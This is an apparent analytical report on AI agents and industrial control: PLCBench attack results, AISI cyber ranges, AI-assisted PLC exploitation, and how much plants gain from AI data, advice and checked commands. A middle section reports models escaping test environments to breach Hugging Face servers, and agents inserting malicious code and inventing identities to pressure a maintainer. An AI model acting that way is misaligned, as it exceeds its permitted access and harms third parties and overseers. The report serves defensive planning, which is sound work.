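*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could push a process into a harmful state and hold it there while a controller worked against the change, which is harder than moving a robotic arm once. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs to simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heater, a process that heats and mixes liquid, and a set of four linked tanks. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful objective and some live readings. The agent had to work out the PLC's protocol and the meaning of its stored values itself.

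Five AI models made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations, for a total of 240 runs. A run ended after 100 actions or one hour. Fixed rules scored each run from network records and the simulated process, so an agent's claims of success didn't count.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 |
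| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Held an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 141 of the 142 runs where the agent could read from the PLC, it could also write to it. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable, but many real ones also accept commands without checking who sent them. An agent given a network connection to such a controller only for reading can probably write to it as well. An operator who wants data to flow only outward needs something that enforces the direction, such as a data diode.

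Most of the early failures came from unfamiliar equipment. Agents read data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the PLCs, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. When the researchers ran the same four processes on software PLCs that all used one common protocol, agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an unusual protocol slows agents down but is not a lasting security boundary.

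In another 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but failed to hold the harmful state. The four linked tanks were the hardest, because the agent had to raise the level in one tank while holding another within a narrow range. The heater's automatic trip acted only above 135°C, which left the harmful range between 130°C and 135°C unprotected. In 20 of the 36 heater runs where the agent changed a relevant value, it held the harmful state for the required time.

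Extra process readings raised the agents' successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched runs, although the agents were no better at connecting to the PLC. A copy of plant data can help an agent that later finds a way to send commands, even though the copy alone can't move a valve. Plants that export detailed data should consider this when deciding who may read it.

The average success rate was 31%, but GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. OpenAI has since released a newer model, so an operator planning equipment for the next decade should give more weight to the best result than to the average.

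The tests left out much of what protects a real plant. The agents started with network access to the PLC, no operator intervened, and each simulation involved a single controller. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a harmful state would have broken any equipment.

### Can agents get as far as the controller?

AISI has tested how far AI models get in an attack on an industrial control system. It used "Cooling Tower", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that models such an attack in seven steps. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautioned that this does not necessarily show the model is weak at attacking control equipment, because it got stuck in the IT part of the network. GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT steps, according to The Decoder.

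A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. No title on AISI's blog through October 2026 refers to a newer test on this range. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The change within a month is more informative than the rate, because a plant that had relied on its office network to stop this model could have lost that protection when the model was updated.

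Both of AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for triggering an alarm.

Well-defended systems are still much harder for AI agents to attack. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but this ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but averaged only 52% on tests of evading detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. These tests didn't focus on OT, and many control systems are far from fully hardened because operators can't easily patch equipment that runs day and night.

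AI models' written attack plans look more impressive than their actions. The security company Frenos made 2,520 requests to 10 models for complete plans to attack water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the best three models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, while the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did so in 36.2%. Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and it acknowledged that the models sometimes omitted critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. A plan with those faults would fail at a real plant, so the 90% figure is best read as an upper limit.

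### Forescout's damaged PLC

Researchers at the security company Forescout already had a way to run their own code on one programmable logic controller (PLC) made by WAGO, and they used Claude to help adapt it to a second WAGO model. Such PLCs control equipment at water utilities, among other places (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

The work succeeded, but it took considerable guidance from the researchers, and the final stage alone cost more than $500 in model usage fees. Forescout concluded that difficulty, cost and the need for specialists will for now make easier attacks more attractive. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* points out that this reasoning applies more to criminals looking for a quick profit than to governments, since $500 is a negligible expense for a state.

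When the team tried to go beyond its first success, it accidentally left the PLC permanently unusable. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records this as the destruction of hardware. An operator's own agent can also accidentally disable a live controller by experimenting on it, even when the agent is only trying to diagnose a fault.

### AI agents in real networks

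The best-documented attempt to use AI against a real utility's control systems is an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which Dragos reported in May 2026. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into the utility and eight other Mexican government bodies, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal until learning that the network contained an interface to operational technology (OT). Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target and, on the attacker's instruction, tried to get in by guessing passwords, but the utility's passwords were strong enough to keep it out.

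An ordinary defence stopped the attempt, but the model had identified this machine as a route to the plant, which the attacker apparently didn't know. Operators can no longer expect an intruder in the office network to miss the connection to OT.

Agents have also broken into real organisations without anyone ordering an attack. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for information that would help them pass a test. Hugging Face's security team eventually detected and stopped the intrusion, according to Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations.

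AISI then found a similar problem in its own testing. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. A private testing company reported unsanctioned actions by its models at about the same time, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

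None of these accounts describes an agent reaching industrial equipment. They still matter to plant operators, because these organisations specialise in AI and had intended to keep their tests contained. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as near-misses. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) makes a similar case for utilities and hospitals. The comparison is limited because the models in these tests were working on hacking tasks, and a purchasing agent normally isn't. But a plant's security plan should allow for an agent that reaches its systems while doing a harmless task for someone else.

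### Does process knowledge still protect plants?

Sending a command to an exposed controller has been easy for years, yet few attackers have broken machinery. The security company Kaspersky suggests this is because most intruders who reach a controller don't understand the industrial process well enough to damage it. It reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and described many attempts to interfere with industrial automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

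Kaspersky's review describes two cases involving Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings in a refrigeration system, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The replacement compressors didn't match the originals, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The second case involved ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. It had a working routine for spreading by USB drive, but the part that would have changed the chlorine dose was unfinished. An error also made the program delete itself before reaching that part.

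Many people look for industrial controllers on the internet, but very few try to change anything on them. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, according to Help Net Security. All the attempts to write data came from a single machine.

*PLCBench* tests whether an AI agent can fill this gap in knowledge, and its results partly support Kaspersky. Agents failed to reach the objective in 62 of the 137 runs in which they changed a value that mattered. But GPT-5.5 failed in only 2 of 40. It learned enough about each process by changing a value, watching the response and trying again.

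But the simulated processes were small, and the researchers gave every agent a description of the process and a clear objective. Someone attacking a refinery with hundreds of interacting control loops would have to work out which combinations of changes cause damage and which only trigger a shutdown. The need for this knowledge probably still protects large, complicated plants from most attackers. It gives much less protection to a tank, a heater or a pump, the kind of equipment small utilities mostly run.

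Kaspersky expects the gap to narrow for another reason. Industrial companies are putting their OT problems to public AI models, and it believes attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there. Security specialists who spoke to Alspach for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026) agree that AI makes specialised equipment easier to attack, but say it also helps defenders protect systems that were previously difficult to secure.

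### What happens at a live plant

Attackers have recently caused physical damage without any known help from AI. In the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. In a more recent attack in France, hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires. Yeni Şafak's report doesn't link that attack to AI either.

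The lack of a public attribution to AI is limited evidence that no agent was involved, because a command from an agent can look exactly like one from a person in a controller's log. Investigators established AI's role in Monterrey because they had the attacker's AI-written code, but they won't always have such material. Still, the lack of cases suggests that attackers could do all this damage without AI, and that those who already understand a process may have little need for it.

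It is also unclear how often a harmful command would break something. Booz Allen itself says the effect at a real site would depend on the plant's layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access. At the water works, a float switch wired to the motor would protect the pump from all three kinds of agent described above, because an agent can't defeat the switch through software. If the last safeguard is a networked computer, an agent may be able to reach it, as the attackers behind the 2017 TRITON malware reached a plant's safety controllers.

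The largest gap in the evidence is how a plant's staff would respond. In *PLCBench*, 40 of the 115 runs that held an abnormal state for five seconds never held the full harmful state for thirty, which suggests that staff may have time to intervene. Zhou and colleagues included no operators in the test and did not measure how much time they would have, which will differ greatly between processes. The water works' tank took 84 minutes to empty, long enough for someone to investigate, if something other than the stuck sensor alerted them.

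## What AI access is worth to a plant at each level

The benefit of letting an AI agent send commands is the amount they save beyond what the plant could save without them. Suppose a chemical plant spends £20m a year on energy and maintenance. It saves £600,000 by exporting data to an AI system that gives early warning of faults. Following the system's advice saves another £400,000, and letting it send checked commands saves a further £400,000. All three savings are net of the AI system's running costs.

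| Access level | Added yearly saving | Total saving | Share of the £20m bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No connection | £0 | £0 | 0% |
| Data out only | £600,000 | £600,000 | 3% |
| Advice carried out by a person | £400,000 | £1.0m | 5% |
| Checked commands | £400,000 | £1.4m | 7% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a 7% saving, but the plant would still save 5% if it did not let the AI send commands. Allowing commands would add only the other 2 percentage points, worth £400,000.

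### Data out only

An AI system that only receives data can compare records from machines that different people look after. Krans and Idzikowski give the example of a new welding machine whose electrical noise makes another machine fail intermittently. An operator checking only the failing machine may take a long time to find the cause. A model with both sets of records could match the failures to the times the welding machine was running. The same data supports predictive maintenance, which lets staff replace a worn bearing during a planned stop.

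Security staff can use exported data too. A monitoring system outside the plant could receive a copy of the network traffic and alert them when an office computer starts writing to a PLC it has never contacted. Someone at the plant would still have to block the traffic. Such tools are far from complete protection. Help Net Security reports that only 18% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey were very confident that their OT security tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack.

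The plant needs sensors, a historian, a one-way link and a second historian outside the control network. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the plant push data out, so that the AI system needs no standing access to that network.

False alarms are a common reason this arrangement fails. Suppose a plant has 100 pumps, and two of them will break down next month. A model that catches 90% of coming breakdowns and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps would raise about seven alarms on average, and fewer than two of them would be real. Staff who keep opening healthy pumps may start to ignore the warnings. The model can also miss real faults because of drift or packets lost on the one-way link.

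Reliable figures for the savings are harder to find than descriptions of the technique. The agencies' guidance includes a fictional business case in which the targets are to cut a generator's downtime by 25% and its maintenance costs by 15% with AI. Because the case is fictional, these targets aren't evidence of what a plant will save.

### Advice that an operator carries out

Google's data centres show that AI can save energy through advice alone. In 2016, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system recommended settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

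DeepMind switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre and reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy, which cut the energy the site used beyond its computing equipment by 15%. DeepMind was measuring its own product at its parent company's site, and its published graph shows one typical day of testing.

Advice needs little equipment beyond the outbound link and a screen, but it takes operators' time. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's operators said the recommendations required too much effort and supervision to carry out. This complaint, more than any shortfall in savings, led Google to let the system send commands.

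An agent that can't send commands can still give bad advice. Suppose the chlorine sensor at the water works is dirty and reads too low. The agent recommends a higher setpoint, and the operator, who sees the same low reading, has no reason to object. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. Here, the operator could test a water sample by hand before raising the dose.

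Approval can also become routine. After 500 good recommendations, an operator has little reason to examine the next one closely, especially if another arrives every few minutes. The plant then pays for the operator's time but gets little protection from it. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the problem, because it is high both when the advice is good and when operators have stopped reading it. A plant could test for this by including some wrong recommendations in simulator training. It could also limit the agent to a few recommendations per shift, with reasons that an operator has time to check.

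### Checked commands, step by step

At the water works, where the chlorine setpoint is currently 0.8 milligrams per litre, the filter between the agent and the PLC might work like this:

1. **Equipment limits.** The filter rejects any setpoint below 0.5 or above 1.0. A request for 8.0, perhaps from a misplaced decimal point, stops here.
2. **Rate of change.** The setpoint can move by at most 0.05 every ten minutes. If the agent wants 1.0, it needs at least half an hour to get there.
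3. **Normal range.** The works usually runs between 0.6 and 0.9, so the filter alerts an operator when the agent requests 0.95, even though the equipment can handle it.
4. **Human sign-off.** A request to change the low-chlorine alarm waits until a person approves it.
5. **Return to ordinary control.** If the agent sends nothing for 15 minutes, or the measured chlorine leaves its permitted range, the PLC returns to the operators' own setpoint of 0.8.

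The last step needs a timer because, without one, a failed connection leaves the agent's latest value in place. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) compares a failed language-model call to a lost network message, after which the controller keeps using the old setting, which may no longer be right.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a working fallback in the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves the range of 45 to 85°C during production, the PLC restores its usual rules, and the AI resumes control once the temperature recovers. Resuming automatically keeps the AI in use, but the AI could repeatedly drive the system to its limit and rely on the PLC to bring it back within range. A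 plant with more at risk could require an operator to switch the AI back on.

Hard limits also make the effect of an error easier to analyse. Du and Chan write the AI's chosen setting as the ideal setting plus an error, δ. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the setting, the error changes that output by at most L × |δ|. At the water works, the filter keeps |δ| to 0.5 or less as long as the ideal setting is between 0.5 and 1.0. Engineers can check whether the process stays stable under a disturbance of that size. Du and Chan call this a design template and say formal stability proofs for such systems are still largely missing.

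### What the checks miss

A series of commands can cause harm even if each one passes the checks. For example, the water works' 120-cubic-metre tank starts 70% full, with 40 cubic metres an hour flowing both in and out. Suppose the filter allows pumping rates from 20 to 80 cubic metres an hour and increases of up to 10 every ten minutes. The agent raises the rate to 50, 60, 70 and then 80, and leaves it there.

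Every value is within the normal range, and every increase is small enough to pass the filter. But the tank loses 10 cubic metres in the first half hour, then 40 an hour. If the level sensor works, the PLC stops the pump after about two hours, when the level reaches 10%. If the sensor is stuck, the tank is empty after 2 hours and 21 minutes. The filter misses the problem because it checks the pumping rate, while the harm depends on how long that rate lasts.

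In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an AI run the cooling plants of two sites. They could guarantee that each setting stayed within its limits. But they could keep later temperatures and other plant readings within limits only if a model predicted them correctly.

Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, tested a forecast check of this kind on recorded data from an experimental water-treatment plant. They added artificial disturbances to a tank's level readings and asked a language model for three ways to drain the tank. A forecasting model then estimated the result of each proposal. The language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was already too full, and the check blocked those proposals.

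In eight of the 15 trials, the forecast level passed the critical limit of 1,000 millimetres, and the chosen action brought it below the limit in five. In the other three, the check approved a command that drained the tank too little, because it required only that the best proposal improve on doing nothing. The true success rate may be lower, since Gopali and colleagues used a simplified formula for the effect of draining and scored each action with the same forecast used to approve it. They did not test the system on a live plant.

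Some rules can limit a sequence of actions without a forecast. At Darmstadt, the AI could not switch off a combined heat and power unit until the unit had run for three hours, which prevented wear from frequent restarts. The water works could cap the total volume pumped in any two hours. Such rules only prevent harms that an engineer has anticipated, and a cap gives no extra protection if it relies on the same stuck sensor as the agent.

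### What have commands saved in real facilities?

By 2018, Google's AI directly controlled cooling in several data centres. It sent new settings every five minutes, which the local control system checked before applying. Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. They had restricted the AI to a narrower operating range for safety and expected larger savings as they widened it.

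The 30% saving for commands is lower than the 40% Google reported for advice, but the two figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to tell which method saves more. The comparison with past performance is also less reliable, because other changes at the data centres could have contributed to the improvement.

Luo and colleagues, who worked for DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, used a stronger test. They alternated daily between the AI and Trane's standard controller, so both ran in similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at a university's cooling plant and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as two live field experiments and cautions that they aren't a broad, lasting rollout.

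The chemical company ENEOS Materials has used AI control for much longer. At its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa (2023) supplied a system that learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones score highest.

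The system learned on a simulator. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In early 2022, the AI controlled the column for 35 days without operators taking over. Rule-based limits restricted its commands, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remained active. An ENEOS manager said at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the system had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

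Yokogawa reports a 40% cut in steam use and related carbon emissions compared with manual control. That figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain one column's liquid level, so it doesn't represent savings on a whole plant's energy bill. ENEOS chose this task because conventional controllers had not solved it. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article, so the account of the four years comes from the supplier and its customer.

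The Darmstadt experiment is the only one of these cases measured by university researchers with no supplier among the authors. In a 90-day simulation, the AI cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three-day runs on the real heating network, costs were higher with the AI, at 8.6 cents against 8.3 with ordinary rules. The heat supply also fell further short of its target temperature with the AI, by 3.5°C against 1.1°C.

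The simulation predicted an 18% saving, but the real test showed a 4% loss, even though the researchers had calibrated the simulation with real data. The test lasted only three days, and the real runs started at different temperatures. Even so, a plant should be sceptical of a supplier's savings estimate that comes only from a simulation.

| Case | Reported result | Compared with | Who measured it |
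|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advice (DeepMind) | 40% less cooling energy | Recommendations switched off | Developer, at its parent company |
| Google, commands (Gamble and Gao) | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Past performance | Developer and owner |
| Two cooling plants (Luo and colleagues) | 9% and 13% less energy | Standard controller on alternate days | Developer and controls supplier |
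| ENEOS column (Yokogawa) | 40% less steam | Manual control | Supplier and customer |
| Darmstadt heating (Lademann and colleagues) | About 4% higher operating cost | Ordinary rules | University researchers |

None of these cases shows how much commands add to good advice, which the chemical plant example puts at £400,000. The 9% and 13% savings are the most useful check on that figure, but they compare commands with ordinary control, so they include whatever advice alone would have saved. At those rates, if the chemical plant's £800,000 from advice and commands came entirely from energy, the AI would have to control equipment that uses £6.2m to £8.9m of energy a year, or up to 44% of the £20m bill. The £400,000 for commands is therefore probably too high for many plants.

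### Language-model agents in the laboratory

The AI systems at Google, ENEOS and Darmstadt were built to adjust a fixed set of controls. Agents built on general language models have a much weaker record in process control. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested such agents at Imperial College London with funding from ABB, an industrial automation manufacturer.

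The agents had to keep the average temperature of two small heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. One agent proposed power settings, and others checked the proposals and asked for corrections. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the results with a PID controller, a standard formula that corrects for the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

On the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID. In a simulation, it was 0.62 with GPT-3.5 and 0.21 with PID. The agent's error was about a third larger on the hardware and about three times as large in the simulation, although the paper's abstract describes the performance as similar. The simulation paused for 30 seconds to let the agent decide, which a real process wouldn't do.

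On the hardware, the agent took an average of 34 seconds, and up to 73, to choose a setting. The heaters meanwhile kept running on the old setting, so the agent was soon working from out-of-date temperatures. This led to more corrections and longer delays. The models also made mistakes about the physics, such as ignoring heat loss or giving both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. In one example, a model's temperature forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds.

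Vyas and Mercangöz also gave the models abstract maps of plant states and asked for a route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o got its first route wrong in up to 20% of cases, depending on the size of the map, but always found a valid one within five corrections. Planning a recovery may therefore suit language models better than continuous control, but the maps were random, not based on real plant faults.

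The study used small, slow equipment and a single temperature target, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. The delay is a more basic obstacle for a process that needs a response within a fraction of a second. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest having the model start by giving advice, and Du and Chan would have it adjust goals occasionally while a fast conventional controller keeps the process stable. Either way, the plant still has to maintain its existing controller.

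### Free commands

Besides adjusting setpoints, an agent with free commands could rewrite a controller's program, change an alarm or restart equipment after a fault that no engineer had foreseen. This might shorten a stoppage at night when no specialist is on site. The agent would need write access to controllers and perhaps to the engineering workstation, and the plant would need tested backups of every program the agent could change.

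The savings at Google, ENEOS and the two cooling plants all came from systems whose commands passed through local checks, so they don't show that removing the checks would save more. Krans and Idzikowski describe agents that update control logic on their own as a longer-term prospect. They expect human oversight to continue in hazardous environments, partly because models that work well in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes.

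If nothing checks its commands, a mistaken or manipulated agent can also remove safeguards such as the pump's stop level. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A plant considering unchecked commands should therefore ask for a measurement of how much more they save than checked commands, and assume no extra saving until it has one.

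### A model inside the isolated zone

A plant can avoid an outside connection by running the AI on its own servers. The data stays on site, and the model keeps working if the internet fails. Responses may also arrive faster and more predictably. The plant can still choose whether the model only reads data, gives advice or sends commands, and commands still need the same checks.

Small models made for one task lose little when they run inside an isolated plant. Yokogawa sells its control AI to run on computers installed beside the equipment, and ENEOS kept using the same model after modifying its plant during maintenance. Other models need regular retraining. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day on the latest readings, which an isolated plant could also do if it had the computers and staff.

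General language models lose more from isolation, because many of the strongest run only on their suppliers' servers. In the simulated heater test, two LLaMA models running on a local graphics card had average errors of 1.88 and 2.12 degrees, about three times the error of GPT-3.5 in the cloud. On the largest fault-recovery maps, a small local model found a valid route in 30% of cases, while GPT-4o always found one. Those local models were small and are now old, so the gap may be narrower on better hardware, but a plant should measure the gap on its own tasks.

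Updates also reach an isolated model late because someone has to bring in each new version, usually on removable media. However, staff can test each version thoroughly and know that a supplier won't change it overnight. Krans and Idzikowski note that local hosting can increase cost and complexity. The plant also has to buy enough computing power for its busiest periods.

### What isolation costs one plant

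Isolation has costs even for a plant that wants no AI. Many of them come from having no inbound connection, so a plant with an outbound data diode still has some of them.

| Cost | Outbound data only | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Late patches | Updates still arrive by hand | Updates arrive by hand |
| Less outside visibility | Small, because outside staff see a copy of the readings | Outside staff depend on reports from the site |
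| Site visits | For repairs and program changes | Also for diagnosis |
| Manual transfer | Files going in | Files going in and out |
| Duplicate servers | Local logins and backups, plus an outside copy of the data | Local logins, backups and analysis tools |

Suppose the chemical plant cuts every link. It now needs 30 specialist visits a year instead of remote sessions, which cost £60,000 at £2,000 per visit. Staff spend an hour each working day carrying and scanning files, which costs £15,000 a year. Duplicate servers and their upkeep cost £75,000. One fault a year lasts five hours longer because a specialist has to travel, which adds £50,000 at £10,000 per lost hour. The total is £200,000.

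The plant also loses the £1.4m a year that AI would save at the checked-command level, so full disconnection costs it £1.6m a year. If an on-site model recovered half of the £1m from data and advice, the cost would fall to £1.1m. A plant that keeps its outbound data link and its engineers' remote sessions but refuses commands from agents gives up only £400,000. But it must make sure that no agent can use an engineer's session, for example by running on the laptop that opens it.

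The £200,000 excludes the cost of late patches because that cost depends on what goes wrong. An air gap makes a known software flaw harder to exploit from outside, so the plant can often wait for a planned shutdown to install the fix. Until then, an infected drive or laptop could still exploit the flaw. To estimate the cost, the plant would need to know how long it usually delays patches and how many devices people connect during that time.

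## What isolation costs when many sites must work together

The operator of a chemical plant can work out the cost of an air gap from the plant's own accounts, but the operator of a battery that helps to balance a power grid can't, because part of the cost falls on other sites. The grid's control centre needs status data from the battery, and the battery needs instructions from the control centre, but an air gap delays both.

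A function fails when its messages take longer to arrive than the interval at which it has to act. Reading a number off a screen and phoning it through takes a couple of minutes, and carrying a file on a scanned drive might take an hour. Both are fast enough for next month's maintenance plan but too slow for a signal that changes every two seconds.

### How long each function can wait

The best-documented intervals come from electricity. PJM runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states. According to PJM (2021), generators that help regulate the grid's frequency exchange data every two seconds, and PJM receives the data it uses for dispatch (deciding how much each plant should produce) every ten seconds. *Balancing Authority Control*, a North American reliability standard, requires the data that shows whether an area is in balance to be collected at least every six seconds. Modo Energy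 (2025), a market-analytics firm, reports that PJM clears its markets for regulation, energy and reserves every five minutes.

Gas moves more slowly, and US interstate pipelines take customers' shipping requests in five rounds a day. Ports set their own intervals for berth plans, and factories set theirs for maintenance, so those two rows of the table are approximate.

| Function | Interval | Strongest separation it tolerates |
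|---|---|---|
| Frequency regulation across a grid | 2 to 6 seconds | Two-way link, with limits enforced at the plant |
| Power dispatch | 5 minutes | Data out only, with orders by telephone, if there are few sites |
| Gas scheduling | Hours | Air gap between the scheduling office and the pipeline controls; staff enter the schedule |
| Port berth planning | Hours | Air gap between the planning office and the cranes; staff enter the plan |
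| Maintenance planning | Weeks | Air gap; staff carry the records out |

A function that needs a two-way link doesn't necessarily need an AI agent on it. PJM calculates its regulation signal with a fixed formula, so a grid can have very fast links and still keep agents off them. The danger is that an agent with access to the control centre for some other reason may be able to reach every plant the centre commands.

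### A control centre, a gas plant and 40 batteries

Suppose a small grid has one 400-megawatt (MW) gas plant and 40 batteries of 20 MW each. Supply has to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its target, which is 60 hertz in North America.

Each site reports its output to the control centre, and the batteries also report how much energy they have left. From these reports and its own measurements, the centre calculates the area control error, which is roughly:

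error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − target frequency)

B is the number of megawatts the area is expected to contribute for each hertz of frequency deviation. If B is 1,000 and the area exports 70 MW instead of the 100 it should while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, the error is −30 − 20 = −50 MW, so the area needs 50 MW more.

The centre then shares out the 50 MW. Until October 2025, PJM did this with two signals. PJM's *Manual 12 Balancing Operations* (2017) describes a smoothed signal for traditional plants and a second signal, suited to batteries, that contains the remaining fast changes. In the fictional grid, the centre might ask the gas plant for 30 MW and each battery for half a megawatt, then change those numbers two seconds later. Each site also gets a new base level of output every five minutes.

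The other 39 batteries can easily cover the half megawatt lost when one disconnects. But if all 40 disconnect, the grid loses most of its fast regulation, and the gas plant has to follow the fast changes alone, which it may be too slow to do. This could happen even if each owner reasonably decided that isolating its own battery would do almost no harm.

Several things can replace the lost messages for a while, and the quickest is local control, which needs no messages. The gas plant's governor measures the frequency and adjusts the output. At a typical setting, known as 5% droop, a 5% fall in frequency would raise output by the plant's full rated output. A fall of 0.06 hertz is 0.1%, so it raises output by 2% of the rated output, or 8 MW. Batteries can respond in the same way. Local control stops the frequency from falling further but doesn't bring it back to 60 hertz, because the extra output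 shrinks as the frequency recovers. The centre has to close the remaining gap using reserves at sites that are still connected.

Telephone orders can replace dispatch signals, but only for a few sites. If a call takes two minutes, a dispatcher can make two calls in each five-minute interval. One dispatcher could handle the gas plant, but the 40 batteries would need 20 dispatchers.

Someone also has to be on site to take the call, and many battery sites have no staff. Without a person or a local fallback, a disconnected battery may keep following its last order. If it has 10 megawatt-hours left and that order was to discharge at 10 MW, it will be empty in an hour.

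Grid operators already have to plan for losing their control centre. *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, a reliability standard, allows them up to two hours to get backup functions fully running and requires a procedure for operating until then. An operator that wants to isolate its sites could start from that procedure, but the procedure would have to work for far longer than two hours.

### Which gains from agents need a two-way link?

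Much of the AI entering grid coordination handles decisions that aren't urgent. In April 2025, PJM announced a project with Google to use AI in processing applications to connect new power plants. Those applications take months or years to process, so the software doesn't need a connection to a running plant. In the early deployments that Lee describes at battery, solar and wind farms, however, agents make operating decisions.

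For the fictional batteries, only part of the gain from an agent may depend on a live connection. Suppose the agent's better timing earns an extra £5 per megawatt-hour, and each battery sells 20 megawatt-hours a day. The gain is £36,500 a year per battery, or £1.46m for all 40. If 60% of it comes from a plan made the day before, staff could check the plan each evening and send it through the existing dispatch system. The agent would need to send commands only for the other 40%, worth £584,000 a year. A fixed rule that reacts to prices might capture part of that too.

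An agent that commands many sites can also make the same mistake at all of them. The grid might keep 400 MW in reserve to cover the loss of its gas plant. If the agent wrongly stops all 40 batteries while they are discharging at full power, the grid loses 800 MW. A filter at each battery wouldn't prevent this, since stopping is a normal command for one battery. The fleet as a whole needs a limit, for example on how many megawatts the agent may change in five minutes.

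Operators can also lose access to an agent they depend on. In his essay on AI in critical infrastructure, Dragos' chief executive asks what happens to a plant if its AI supplier goes bankrupt or is bought, and advises operators to record where they depend on AI and keep the ability to run without it. To run without AI, a network of sites needs both its old control program and people who can still coordinate the sites at the speed the process requires.

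### What happened when operators lost their links

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 it found ransomware on its office network and shut down the pipeline, saying it wanted to keep the attack away from its control systems. The pipeline can carry 2.5 million barrels a day and began restarting about five days later, so the shutdown held up as much as 12.5 million barrels. The company also paid a ransom of about $4.4m, roughly half of which the US authorities later recovered.

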